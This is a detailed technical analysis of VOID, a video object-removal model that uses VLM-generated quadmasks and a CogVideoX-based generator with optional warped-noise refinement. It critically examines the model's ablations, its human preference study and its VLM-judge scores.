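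In a quadmask, the removed object has a precise outline, while the affected region is blocky. For the training pairs, the rendering software determines which areas change, and the researchers round those areas to grid cells to match the masks VOID gets in use, which come partly from a VLM that picks cells from a grid. The rounding probably also helps the network learn how objects fall. Exact masks would have traced the falling object in every frame, and the network could have learned only to fill in the outline.

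Resizing and compression can blur the mask's four values, so Netflix's code for running the model, *Add diffusers/pipeline_void.py*, rounds them back. Brightness up to 31 becomes 0, up to 95 becomes 63, up to 191 becomes 127, and higher values become 255. The code then inverts the scale, so the network gets 1 for "remove", about 0.75 for "overlap", 0.5 for "affected" and 0 for "keep". Where a black object borders a white background in the mask, resizing averages the two to grey, and the rounding can leave a thin rim labelled "overlap" or "affected", though a rim of a pixel or so is unlikely to matter much.

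### From clicks to a quadmask

Nobody has to draw all this by hand. According to the paper, the software builds a quadmask in six steps:

1. The user clicks on a few points of the object to remove.
2. Segment Anything 2, a segmentation model from Meta, turns the clicks into $\mathbf{M}_o$.
3. A VLM receives the video and $\mathbf{M}_o$ and lists the objects that the removal would affect, with a description of each.
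4. Segment Anything 3, a newer version that accepts written descriptions, outlines those objects. This gives $\mathbf{M}_a^{\text{orig}}$.
5. The VLM receives that mask, along with the video under a coarse grid, and lists the cells in each frame that may contain effects. This gives $\mathbf{M}_a^{\text{count}}$.
6. The program combines the masks by the rules above.

The repository differs from this in two ways. Motamed and colleagues mention only Segment Anything 2 and Gemini in the README and on the model card, not Segment Anything 3. The README is probably incomplete, because Segment Anything 2 works from clicks and boxes and can't find an object from a phrase like "the cup". *VOID VLM-Mask-Reasoner*, a public demo that runs the repository's mask code, uses Segment Anything 3 for that step.

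The order of the steps also differs, which may matter more. In the demo, as in the README's list of stages, the VLM finishes before Segment Anything 3 outlines anything. The VLM therefore picks its grid cells without the mask of affected objects that it receives in the paper's version. Motamed and colleagues don't report whether this changes the results.

The demo's code also suggests how coarse the grid is, since it sets a minimum grid size of eight. If that refers to the shorter side of the frame, a frame at VOID's default resolution of 672 by 384 pixels has 14 by 8 cells, each 48 pixels square. A falling mug might fit into one or two of them.

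The clicks also need care, because the demo passes Segment Anything 2 both the points clicked in the first frame and a box drawn around them with a small margin. A single click produces a box only 20 pixels across, even if the object is a person who fills half the frame. That may be why the instructions are to click on several spots.

If the quadmask is wrong, the user can correct it in an editor that shows it beside the video. One tool switches a grid cell between "affected" and "keep", and another between "remove" and "keep". The editor also has a brush for individual pixels and a button that copies the mask from the previous frame. The README doesn't describe a separate switch for the overlap value. After saving, the user has to generate the video again from the start.

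### Where things change and how they move

This design splits the physical prediction between the VLM, which determines where the scene will change, and the video model, which determines what happens there. For the cup, the VLM marks the cells between the palm and the table, and the video model generates the fall, including whether the cup tips, how it speeds up and how it comes to rest.

The division isn't entirely strict. The VLM lists cells for each frame separately, so the mask can also indicate the rough timing of the fall. The user also supplies a short text describing the scene after the removal. For two of the sample clips in the repository, the texts are "A lime falls on the table" and "A ball rolls off the table", which state the outcome. The text for the pillow clip is only "Two pillows are on the table", so the network has to infer that the pillow should no longer be squashed.

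To measure what the mask contributes, Motamed and colleagues trained another version of VOID on the full data with a much simpler mask, which marks the object in black and everything else in light grey. This mask requires no VLM and lets the network change any part of the frame. They also ran the standard VOID with quadmasks from three VLMs. Gemini 3 Pro scored all the results on the same 75 real videos.

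| Criterion | Simple mask | Quadmask, Gemini 3 Pro | Quadmask, GPT-5.2 | Quadmask, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction and physics | 3.30 | 3.66 | 3.49 | 3.75 |
| Object removal | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Background and artifacts | 3.04 | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Temporal consistency | 4.04 | 4.44 | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| Preservation | 4.22 | 4.88 | 4.94 | 4.86 |
| Sharpness | 4.06 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 3.42 |
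| Total | 23.39 | 26.12 | 24.34 | 23.91 |

VOID scored 2.73 points more with Gemini's quadmasks than with the simple mask. Well over half of the gain came from the background score, which rose by 1.06, and the preservation score, which rose by 0.66. The physics score rose by only 0.36. The quadmask therefore seems to help mainly by showing the network what not to change.

Training on the new pairs raised Generative Omnimatte's physics score from 2.30 to 3.30 even with the simple mask, and the quadmask added another 0.36. So about three-quarters of VOID's improvement in physics over the model it started from came without a VLM helping to locate the changes. This estimate is rough because it compares single training runs and because the texts describing the outcome may have helped every version of VOID.

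With the simple mask, VOID did worse overall than Generative Omnimatte, which scored 24.34. The gap was largest on background (3.04 against 3.81) and preservation (4.22 against 4.92). Motamed and colleagues don't comment on this. A likely reason is that the new training pairs contain much larger changes than removing a shadow. Without a mask that shows where such changes belong, the network may also make them where nothing should change.

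However, the ablation doesn't show how much the overlap value contributes. The simple mask has no overlap value, but it also doesn't narrow down the affected region, and no version in the paper has a narrow region with only three values. The argument from the boy and the ball is logically convincing, but almost all of the benefit could come from the narrower region.

### Three VLMs, the same clicks

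All three VLMs received the same user clicks. Motamed and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro "consistently produces the most reliable masks", with particular improvements in physics and background. The table supports this for background and the total score, but not for physics, where Qwen's masks led to the highest score, 3.75 against Gemini's 3.66. GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead on preservation. It is unclear which Qwen model was used, since the main text lists Qwen-3.5 VL and the supplement lists Qwen3-32B.

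Qwen's lead of 0.09 on 75 videos is too small to show that it is better at physics. The three physics scores are close together, and all are higher than the simple mask's 3.30. Judging by these scores, the choice of VLM apparently made little difference to whether things moved correctly.

Switching from Gemini to Qwen made more difference to how the picture looked. Qwen's masks lowered the scores by 0.80 points for sharpness, 0.59 for object removal and 0.56 for background. These losses are hard to explain because the video model was the same each time. Preservation hardly changed, though it should have suffered too if Qwen had marked larger areas and VOID had to regenerate more of each frame. The drop in object removal is also odd, because the outline of the removed object comes from Segment Anything 2 and the clicks. Perhaps some shadows remained, or perhaps Qwen marked parts of the object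 as affected. Marking them that way would have turned black pixels dark grey, and VOID may erase those less thoroughly. Gemini was also the judge, so it was scoring videos made with its own masks, which may have affected the results.

With GPT-5.2's masks, VOID's total was 24.34, the same as Generative Omnimatte's, and with Qwen's it was lower. VOID's overall lead over its predecessor on this test therefore depended on masks from Gemini 3 Pro, though its lead in physics did not.

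Many people who run VOID use a different VLM from the paper's. The public demo calls Gemini 3 Flash by default, which is smaller and faster than Gemini 3 Pro. *ComfyUI NetflixVoid*, a community version, uses Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, so it doesn't need access to Gemini. An outside benchmark, *PhyCoVE* (2026), ran VOID on 178 removals, 157 of them simulated, using masks made with help from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results from these set-ups depend on the smaller VLM as well as the video model, and may be lower than VOID would score with the paper's configuration.

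### When the marked region is wrong

The paper's experiments don't include deliberately faulty masks, so the effects of a mask error must partly be inferred. The most damaging error is probably an omission. If the VLM misses the cup, the cup gets the value 255 (white), which means "keep". The training masks came from the rendering software, so white areas should have looked the same before and after the removal. A network trained on them will most likely leave the cup hanging in the air, as the older methods do.

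Some ways of running VOID make this error by default. If the call to Gemini fails, the public demo shows a warning and produces a mask with only two values, "remove" and "keep". fal, a company that hosts VOID online, recommends a quadmask but says a two-value mask "also works". A two-value mask may well work for an object that touches nothing, but for the guitarist, it labels the guitar as background to keep. ComfyUI, whose software lets users connect image and video models into workflows, suggests Segment Anything 3 for making the initial mask. A segmentation model can outline the guitarist and the guitar, but not the patch of floor where the guitar would land, because the input shows no object there.

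The VLM can also find the right object but predict the wrong path. Suppose it marks the cup but no cells below it. VOID can then erase the cup but has no marked place to put it, so the cup might vanish, stop at the edge of the marked area, or fall anyway if the network changes the unmarked area. The VLM can get the timing wrong too. A fall from 1 m takes under six frames, so an error of three frames is half the fall. Marking the whole path in every frame avoids timing errors in the mask, but leaves the timing entirely to the video model.

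Marking too much of the frame as changeable seems safer than marking too little. The version of VOID with the simple mask, which marks the whole frame as changeable, lost mostly background quality and kept most of its performance on physics. Because that version was trained on such masks, standard VOID might handle them less well. *AdaEraser* (2026), which presents an object remover that needs no extra training, similarly reports that masks extending slightly beyond the object did little harm, while masks that missed part of the object or its shadow could leave visible remnants.

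*DualEraser* (2026) reports that a remover guided by both text and a mask is more tolerant of incomplete masks. In one clip, the mask covered only part of a hand, and the model still removed the whole hand and arm. Without any mask, PSNR fell by 3.23 decibels on one benchmark and 2.57 on another, and in some clips the model left the object in place or changed something unrelated. This tolerance may not carry over to VOID's harder cases, because a model can see the rest of a partly marked arm in the frame but has much less visual evidence when the mask misses the place where a cup should land.

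VOID's editor lets users fix such errors if they know what should have happened. To correct the cup's path, they have to work out roughly where the cup would be in each frame and mark those cells. This is easier than animating the fall, because the video model still generates the cup. When several objects collide, though, users face much the same difficulty as with Aleph's text prompts.

*EffectLearner* (2026) conditions the video model directly on a small number of tokens instead of a drawn region for the effects. To produce them, a VLM receives a video with the target highlighted and an instruction to analyse its removal. Trained queries then extract information from the VLM's internal states, including how the target moves, what effects it has over time, what the scene should look like afterwards and what should stay the same. The system converts this information into the tokens. In principle,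 they can convey that a cup falls and comes to rest upright, whereas a grid can only mark the cells the cup passes through. But the user can't edit the tokens by hand to move the cup's landing place, as they could with a grid.

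## Generating the new video in one or two passes

Once the quadmask is ready, a video model generates the edited clip. VOID has two sets of trained weights, one for each pass. Pass 1 produces a complete edited video. Pass 2, which is optional, generates the video again to steady objects that bent or stretched in Pass 1.

### Where the network came from

Both passes use models built on CogVideoX, a text-to-video model that Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) developed at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. They trained it on about 35 million captioned clips, averaging six seconds each, and released versions with 2 and 5 billion parameters. VOID uses the larger one.

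CogVideoX is a transformer that puts the text and the patches of video into one long sequence, in which every patch can draw on every other. Many earlier generators saved computation by first relating patches within each frame, then relating patches at the same position across frames. If a person's head moved quickly, its patch in one frame couldn't draw directly on its patch in the frame before, and the head could change between frames. CogVideoX's full attention lets those patches draw on each other directly, although it doesn't guarantee that a moving object keeps its shape.

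Three more rounds of training separate CogVideoX from Pass 1.

| Stage | Who trained it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Video from text |
| CogVideoX-Fun-V1.5-5b-InP | PAI, Alibaba's machine-learning platform | Video from given frames, 85 at a time |
| Public version of Casper | Lee and colleagues | Removing objects with their shadows and reflections |
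| VOID Pass 1 | Netflix and INSAIT | The quadmask and changed motion |
| VOID Pass 2 | Netflix and INSAIT | Starting noise that follows the motion |

VOID's base model is *CogVideoX-Fun* (2024), Alibaba PAI's modified version of the CogVideoX model from Tsinghua and Zhipu. Users download it during set-up from Alibaba's page, which lists these weights as image-to-video. That task is close to inpainting, because making a video from one picture means filling in every later frame.

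The third stage, Casper, has two versions. The one Lee and colleagues described in 2024 ran on Google's Lumiere. VOID starts from the weights they released, which are from a second version trained on CogVideoX-Fun. Lee and colleagues state that this version comes close to the original but doesn't match it. They deliberately trained Casper on changes of colour, such as shadows and reflections. They warn that it may fail on physical interactions and show a trampoline clip as an example.

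Motamed and colleagues argue that training on the simulated pairs "re-enables" the underlying generator's existing ability to produce plausible motion. Some evidence suggests that it had this ability. When people rated CogVideoX-5B for physics simulation, it averaged 0.667 out of 1, against 0.561 for the commercial generator Kling as of July 2024. But the raters judged by eye, in steps of a half and without a real recording for comparison, so the score measures how plausible the motion looked to them.

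### What goes into Pass 1

Motamed and colleagues write the first run as

$$\hat{\mathbf{V}}_{\text{p1}} = \text{VOID}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{V}, \mathbf{M}_q)$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is random noise, $\mathbf{V}$ the source video and $\mathbf{M}_q$ the quadmask. The equation leaves out a fourth input, the short text about the scene after the removal.

The network works on latents, not on the frames themselves. CogVideoX's encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and it stores 16 numbers in each cell of the result. VOID's default frame is 384 pixels high and 672 wide, and the network handles 85 frames at a time, so the latent has

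$$\left(\frac{85-1}{4}+1\right) \times \frac{384}{8} \times \frac{672}{8} = 22 \times 48 \times 84$$

cells. The first frame gets a time slot of its own, and every later slot covers four frames. With 16 numbers per cell that makes about 1.4 million numbers, against 66 million colour values in the original frames.

The noise has this shape too. According to ComfyUI, whose software includes a VOID component, the program encodes the quadmask and the video into 16 channels each and stacks them into 32 channels of conditioning. For every cell, the network therefore receives 16 numbers of noise, 16 for the mask and 16 for the video. ComfyUI calls the video input the "masked video", but the paper's equation lists the video itself, which is also what Casper received.

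The network then groups the cells into patches that span two time slots. An odd number of slots can corrupt the last frame. According to ComfyUI, this may cause jitter or make a subject disappear near the end of the video. Using the standard 22 slots avoids this.

This compression leaves few time slots for a fast event. At 12 frames per second, the rate of the example training clips, one time slot covers a third of a second and one patch covers two-thirds. An object dropped from 1 m lands after 0.45 seconds, so the whole fall may fit within the time span of a single patch. The network has to represent the object's acceleration with the numbers in one or two slots, and the decoder has to turn those numbers into five or six convincing frames.

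VOID's default resolution is also low by film standards. A full-HD frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has eight times as many pixels.

### The text prompt

The text prompt should describe what remains after the removal. In their instructions, Motamed and colleagues give "A table with a cup on it." as a good prompt and "A person being removed from scene." as a bad one. Some sample prompts also describe the outcome, such as "A lime falls on the table" for the clip in which VOID removes a glass.

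Nobody has published a test of how closely VOID follows these prompts. Lee and colleagues found that the original Casper depended mainly on the video and the mask. The prompt "An empty scene" worked for quite different clips, although one about a crowded rock concert did affect the result. But their prompts described backgrounds, which look much the same whatever the prompt says. The words "falls on the table" specify what happens to a lime with nothing under it, so VOID may well rely on its prompts more than Casper did.

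### Fifty denoising steps

CogVideoX mixes clips with noise by a slightly different rule from MiniMax-Remover's. If $x_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from 0 (only noise) towards 1 (a clean clip) as generation proceeds. The network predicts a combination of the two ingredients,

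$$v = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$$

From $x_t$ and the predicted $v$, the program can work out an estimate of the clean latent, $\hat x_0$, and one of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$. It then mixes the two again with a little less noise:

$$x_{t'} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t'}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t'}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

Pass 1 does this 50 times by default, though Netflix's simplified code, *Add diffusers/pipeline_void.py*, defaults to 30. The rule, known as DDIM, adds no new randomness. For a given video, mask and text, the starting noise alone determines the result, and Pass 2 depends on this.

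At each step, classifier-free guidance combines one run with the scene description and one with an empty or "negative" text:

$$\hat v = v_{\text{neg}} + s\,(v_{\text{text}} - v_{\text{neg}})$$

Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 with the negative text and 0.3 with the description. At a scale of $s=6$, the result is $0.2 + 6 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, which amplifies the description's effect. At $s=1$, the negative prediction cancels out and the result is 0.3, so the description still has an effect but it isn't amplified. A scale of 1.0 therefore means no guidance, and the program can skip the second run.

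Pass 1 uses a guidance scale of 1.0. At that setting, the code's default negative prompt, which lists "strange trajectory" and "distortion" among the things to avoid, has no effect. The command for Pass 2 sets the scale to 6.0, so any exaggeration of the prompt happens in that pass. The simplified code uses 1.0 for both passes unless the user changes it, so people who run Pass 2 in different ways may get noticeably different videos.

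Lee and colleagues timed the CogVideoX version of Casper at 66 seconds for 85 frames, with 50 steps and no guidance, on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. VOID's Pass 1 has the same size and settings and should take about as long. With guidance, Pass 2 runs the network twice as many times.

### Clips longer than 85 frames

VOID accepts up to 197 frames, which compress to 50 time slots. The network still handles 85 frames at once, so the program cuts the clip into overlapping windows. *Generative Omnimatte*'s public code works the same way, by a method called temporal multidiffusion. *AVID* (2024), a method for inpainting videos of any length, gives the number of windows as

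$$n = \left\lceil \frac{N' - N}{o} \right\rceil + 1$$

for a clip of $N'$ frames, windows of $N$ frames and a stride of $o$ frames from the start of one window to the start of the next. VOID's instructions don't list a stride. With one of 56 frames, for example, a 197-frame clip would need $112/56 + 1 = 3$ windows, each sharing 29 frames with the next. In multidiffusion, the program runs a denoising step on every window and averages the results where windows overlap, before going on to the next step. This pulls the windows towards one common video, without a visible join.

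Averaging is better at matching textures than at carrying a physical event forward. If the guitar falls in the first window, the third contains no frame of the fall. The source video still shows the guitar at chest height there, but the network has to place it on the floor where it landed in the first window. Only the middle window connects the two. Motamed and colleagues don't test how well positions agree over long clips.

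The simplified code pads clips shorter than 85 frames by appending the clip in reverse until it has enough frames. A 60-frame clip, for example, gets another 25 frames that play backwards. The file contains no step that trims these extra frames.

Frame rate is another difficulty because the input doesn't specify how much time passes between frames. A 1 m fall takes 3.6 frames at 8 frames per second, the rate at which Alibaba PAI trained its version, 5.4 at 12, and 10.8 at 24, the usual rate for film. The simplified code reads every frame of the source without converting the rate. The network may be able to infer the rate from how other things in the clip move. If it instead keeps the pace of its training videos, an object in a clip at 24 frames per second will land in half the time it should.

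### Why a falling guitar bends

Motamed and colleagues report that Pass 1 usually gets the broad motion right, so unsupported objects fall and objects that are no longer blocked keep going. But the moving object may bend, stretch or slowly change its structure. They show this with a falling guitar and a thrown ball.

The researchers think the distortions occur because the source video, a reliable guide when only a shadow has to be removed, never shows the guitar in the position or at the angle it has halfway through its fall. The network has to invent the motion and keep the guitar rigid throughout, and a model with 5 billion parameters is small for that. The researchers saw similar distortions when they had CogVideoX animate a still image with no guidance about motion, so the problem seems to come more from the generator than from the removal training.

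Ordinary starting noise doesn't help either. The program draws it separately for each time slot, so the noise where the guitar's neck will be at one moment is unrelated to the noise where the neck will be at the next.

### Noise that moves with the object

The remedy comes from another Netflix team. In *Go-with-the-Flow*, Burgert, Xu and colleagues (2025) controlled the motion in generated videos by changing only the noise. They took the optical flow of a video with the desired motion and moved the noise along it from frame to frame. They then trained CogVideoX-5B further on 4 million videos with such warped noise, and it learned to make objects move as the noise does.

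A column of four cells shows the idea. Suppose that everything in the column moves down by one cell between two frames.

| Cell | Frame 1 | Frame 2, fresh noise | Frame 2, warped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | −1.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Bottom | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |

In the warped column, 0.8, −1.1 and 0.4 have each moved down one place, 1.5 has left the frame, and the top cell has a new random value. This motion is visible only across frames, so someone who saw just the second frame couldn't tell the two kinds of noise apart.

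Keeping each frame random is the hard part, because diffusion models require noise with a fixed spread and no relation between neighbouring cells. Real motion rarely maps cells one to one. When an object moves away from the camera, two cells may land in one. Averaging their values, say 0.4 and 1.5, would give 0.95, but averages of random numbers vary less than the numbers themselves. The algorithm instead divides the sum by $\sqrt 2$, which gives 1.34 and keeps the original spread. It also records that the merged cell represents two, so that it gets more weight in later mergers.

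When an object comes closer, one cell may have to fill two. Two copies of 0.8 would make the neighbours identical. The algorithm gives them

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2}} + r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2}} - r$$

where $r$ is a new random number with variance $\tfrac12$. If $r$ happens to be 0.6, the two cells get 1.17 and −0.03. Over many draws, the shared part makes the neighbours alike exactly as much as $\pm r$ makes them differ, so they end up uncorrelated, each with the normal spread. Burgert and colleagues confirmed this with Moran's I, a measure of how far neighbouring values resemble each other. Their noise scored 0.00014, about the same as fresh noise, while warping by ordinary interpolation scored between 0.24 and 0.30.

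They also added a setting for how strictly the video should follow the noise. The degradation level $\gamma$ blends the warped noise $\mathbf{Q}$ with fresh noise $\zeta$:

$$\mathbf{Q} \leftarrow \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{Q} + \gamma\,\zeta}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma^2}}$$

VOID's training script for Pass 2 uses $\gamma = 0.3$ by default, which gives the warped noise a weight of 0.92 and the fresh noise 0.39. This is a fairly strict setting. Burgert and colleagues typically generate with $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.5 when copying the motion of a real video, and between 0.5 and 0.7 when a user has dragged objects by hand.

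### From Pass 1 to Pass 2

To run Pass 2, the program estimates the optical flow in the finished Pass 1 video and warps noise along it. A network with the second set of weights then generates the clip again from this noise, using the same source video and quadmask as before. The only information it gets from the Pass 1 video is the motion in the noise. Pass 2 therefore generates the guitar from scratch, and the noise helps keep its parts connected as it falls.

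Motamed and colleagues trained the second set of weights on the same simulated pairs, continuing from Pass 1. During this training, the noise followed the motion in the target video, which was always correct, but in use it follows the motion in Pass 1's output, even when that is wrong. The network therefore learned to rely on the noise and was not trained to correct errors in it.

Burgert and colleagues tested how strongly this kind of noise steers a video. They gave CogVideoX the first frame of each of a set of real clips and compared the tracked positions of objects in its output with those in the originals. The overlap was 0.52 for the ordinary model, which had no information about the motion, and 0.74 with warped noise at $\gamma = 0.5$.

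Pass 2 can therefore fix an object's shape, but it will generally keep a wrong trajectory. If a cup hangs in the air in Pass 1, the flow around it is zero and the noise stays in place, so Pass 2 will most likely produce a sharper, steadier cup that still hangs there. If a guitar bends in Pass 1, the flow also includes some of the bending, but the fresh noise mixed in during training presumably trained the network to ignore small distortions. Burgert and colleagues got good videos even when hand-drawn motion only roughly matched an object.

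Netflix's simplified code handles the noise less carefully than *Go-with-the-Flow*, which shrinks it to latent size in a way that preserves the spread of its values. *Add diffusers/pipeline_void.py* resizes the noise by linear interpolation, which narrows the spread and makes neighbouring values more alike. The code also crops the sides of the Pass 1 video before measuring the flow, then stretches the noise over the full width. Based on the numbers in the code, the noise is in the right place at the centre of the frame but up to 48 pixels off at the left and right edges. It is unclear whether the VOID paper's results came from code with the same steps.

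### Ten videos

In the paper's set-up, the VLM that helps make the quadmask also determines whether a clip needs Pass 2. It checks for substantial new motion, such as a free fall or a changed trajectory, and flagged 10 of the 75 real test videos. The choice is based on expected motion, so a clip that deforms unexpectedly in Pass 1 gets no second run. In the released software, users start Pass 2 with a separate command. On the model's download page, Motamed and colleagues use a different criterion from the paper's. They say Pass 1 is enough for most videos and recommend Pass 2 for longer clips.

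Gemini 3 Pro's average scores for the ten flagged videos, each out of 5, were:

| Criterion | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction and physics | 2.9 | 3.9 | +1.0 |
| Object removal | 4.2 | 4.9 | +0.7 |
| Background and artifacts | 3.7 | 4.0 | +0.3 |
| Temporal consistency | 3.8 | 4.2 | +0.4 |
| Preservation | 4.9 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| Sharpness | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Total (out of 30) | 23.5 | 26.0 | +2.5 |

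Ten videos is a very small sample. The physics scores rose by ten points in all, and two videos going from 0 to 5 could account for that. The paper doesn't give scores for individual clips, so we can't tell whether that happened. Averaged over all 75 videos, the gain in the total score would be a third of a point.

Pass 2 is meant to keep objects stable over time, so it is also surprising that temporal consistency improved by only 0.4, less than physics or object removal. Steadier shapes could explain part of the physics gain, since a guitar that bends like rubber may lose marks for physics even if it falls along the right path. They don't explain why VOID removed the objects more completely. Other possible causes are Pass 2's extra training and, if the researchers used their published settings, its guidance scale of 6.0, which amplifies the effect of a prompt that may state the outcome.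 Running the second set of weights with fresh noise would have separated these causes, but Motamed and colleagues don't report such a test.

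## The authors' own tests, April 2026

The ablations and the Pass 2 scores compare versions of VOID with one another. Motamed and colleagues also compared VOID with six other removers: ProPainter, DiffuEraser, MiniMax-Remover, ROSE, Generative Omnimatte and Runway's commercial editor, Aleph. They asked 25 people to pick the best of seven edits, had three VLMs score the same seven programs, and measured all seven on simulated scenes for which the correct result is known. They did not include EffectErase or the two training-free methods, OmnimatteZero and Object-WIPER.

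### Eighty-one choices out of 125

Each participant judged five clips, drawn at random from a set of 75 real videos. For each clip, they saw the original, a copy with the object to be removed highlighted in green, and the seven edits in random order, and had to choose one edit. Physics, meaning whether the scene showed what would realistically happen, was only one of the criteria they were told to consider. The others were sharpness, steadiness from frame to frame, how well the edited region blended in, and any artifacts.

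The published percentages convert exactly into whole numbers of choices:

| Program | Share | Choices out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| VOID | 64.8% | 81 |
| Runway | 18.4% | 23 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 11.2% | 14 |
| DiffuEraser | 4.0% | 5 |
| ROSE | 1.6% | 2 |
| ProPainter | 0% | 0 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 0% | 0 |

If people had chosen at random, each program would have received about 18 choices. For 125 independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error on VOID's share is

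$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.648 \times 0.352}{125}} \approx 0.084,$$

or 8.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 56% to 73%.

The answers weren't independent, though. Someone who cares mainly about a sharp picture will probably judge all five clips that way, so five answers from one person give less information than five from different people. A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's answers. With $m=5$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the margin grows to about 11 points. In the worst case, $\rho=1$, each person's five answers give only as much information as one, and the margin is 19 points. VOID's share could then be as low as 46%, but Runway's would be at most 34%. The clips also add some uncertainty. With random draws like these, about 13 of the 75 would never have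 come up, while others would have come up several times.

VOID's win is secure, but 64.8% is its share of the votes, not its success rate. The instructions required participants to choose an edit even when all of them were flawed. If VOID's guitar fell too slowly while the other six models left it in the air, VOID would still get the vote. People preferred a rival's edit 44 times, and their votes don't show whether they disliked VOID's physics or its image quality.

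Before they started, participants also saw three examples of object removal from VOID's training data. Examples help because "remove the person" is ambiguous. But in these examples the held object starts in mid-air and drops, as it does in VOID's own edits. Someone who hadn't seen them might have been happy with an edit in which the guitar disappeared along with the guitarist. A second group without the examples would have shown how much they affected the results.

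### How the VLM judges worked

Motamed and colleagues added vision-language models as judges to score more detailed criteria than a single choice can cover. The judges were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, and each worked in two stages.

In the first stage, the VLM receives the unedited clip and the removal instruction. It describes what the object is touching, what should physically happen when it is removed, what the background should look like, which shadows or reflections should disappear, and what should stay the same. The prompt includes sample answers, for instance that a mug should fall if the person holding it is removed.

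In the second stage, the judge receives an edited clip with these notes and gives six scores from 0 to 5. For physics, 5 means all the consequences are correct, 4 allows minor imperfections, 3 means some are correct and others aren't, 2 means major violations, and 0 means the edit doesn't account for them at all. The prompt also includes a warning not to imagine motion in stationary objects.

Having the judge record the expected outcome before it sees an edit is sensible, because a smooth, attractive video could otherwise lead it to accept the wrong outcome. But any mistake in those notes then counts against every edit that gets the physics right.

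The second stage has another weakness. According to the published prompts, the judge receives the edited clip and the notes but not the original, so it has to score how well the scene was preserved from a few words about what should not change. This may explain some odd scores from GPT-5.2. ProPainter leaves everything outside its mask unchanged, yet GPT-5.2 gave it 3.13 for preservation, the lowest of the seven programs. VOID generates every frame from scratch and got the highest score, 4.41. Perhaps GPT-5.2 was marking ProPainter down for its physics a second time. Qwen was too lenient instead, giving five of the seven a perfect 5.00.

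These are the totals out of 30 and the physics scores out of 5:

| Program | Gemini, total | Gemini, physics | GPT-5.2, total | GPT-5.2, physics | Qwen, total | Qwen, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOID | 26.13 | 3.66 | 23.16 | 3.19 | 24.49 | 2.64 |
| Runway | 25.05 | 2.61 | 20.21 | 1.85 | 22.79 | 2.03 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 24.34 | 2.30 | 19.23 | 1.33 | 23.44 | 2.19 |
| ROSE | 24.22 | 2.25 | 18.59 | 1.39 | 22.96 | 1.75 |
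| MiniMax-Remover | 23.46 | 1.94 | 16.31 | 0.81 | 22.45 | 1.68 |
| DiffuEraser | 22.53 | 1.48 | 17.00 | 0.97 | 23.04 | 2.19 |
| ProPainter | 19.05 | 0.82 | 14.55 | 0.76 | 22.21 | 1.93 |

All three judges ranked VOID first, both overall and on physics. Motamed and colleagues write that Runway came second and Generative Omnimatte third "in most cases", which is true of Gemini and GPT-5.2, but Qwen ranked Runway fifth. Qwen's physics scores probably deserve the least weight of the three, because it scored ProPainter above both ROSE and MiniMax-Remover on physics, although ProPainter cannot change how anything outside the hole moves.

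Its totals are also slightly off. VOID's six scores from Qwen add up to 24.30, not 24.49. The judge is prompted to give the total itself, so this may be an addition error by Qwen. The discrepancy doesn't affect the top of the ranking.

### Ahead on physics, level on everything else

Gemini's scores show where VOID's lead over Runway comes from:

| Criterion | VOID | Runway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
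| Interaction and physics | 3.66 | 2.61 | +1.05 |
| Object removal | 4.82 | 4.62 | +0.20 |
| Background and artifacts | 4.10 | 4.16 | −0.06 |
| Temporal consistency | 4.44 | 4.49 | −0.05 |
| Preservation | 4.88 | 4.82 | +0.06 |
| Sharpness | 4.22 | 4.35 | −0.13 |

VOID's lead over Runway comes almost entirely from the physics criterion. Without it, VOID has 22.46 points and Runway 22.44. Runway is slightly ahead on background, steadiness and sharpness, though the margins mean little on 75 clips. VOID's lead was wider in GPT-5.2's scores, at 2.95 points. Physics made up 1.34 of those points, and most of the rest came from object removal and preservation, though the preservation result is suspect for the reason above.

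The prompt labels physics as the primary criterion, but it counts for only 5 of the 30 points. An edit that left a guitar hanging in the air could still score 25 if the picture was otherwise flawless, which is about what Runway averaged with Gemini. *BeyondMasks* describes the same problem in object removal generally, where a video can look realistic even though the model hasn't accounted for how the removed object affected the scene. The physics column is therefore more useful than the total for judging physical correctness.

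VOID's scores in that column are also weaker than its rank suggests. An average of 3.66 falls between "some consequences correct, others not" and "mostly correct". GPT-5.2's 3.19 is close to the first of these, and Qwen's 2.64 is below it. The averages don't show whether VOID gets most clips nearly right or gets some perfect and fails on others, a difference that matters to editors.

Gemini judged the results in this test and also marked the affected regions in VOID's masks. If it wrongly predicted that a ladder would stay up after the person steadying it was removed, the mask would label the ladder as background to keep. VOID would then leave the ladder standing, and that would count as correct under the judge's notes. A rival model that correctly showed the ladder falling would lose points.

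Shared mistakes can't be the main reason VOID came first, because GPT-5.2, which had no part in making the masks, gave it a larger lead than Gemini did. They may still have raised VOID's score of 3.66. They also don't affect the human study, where no VLM did the judging.

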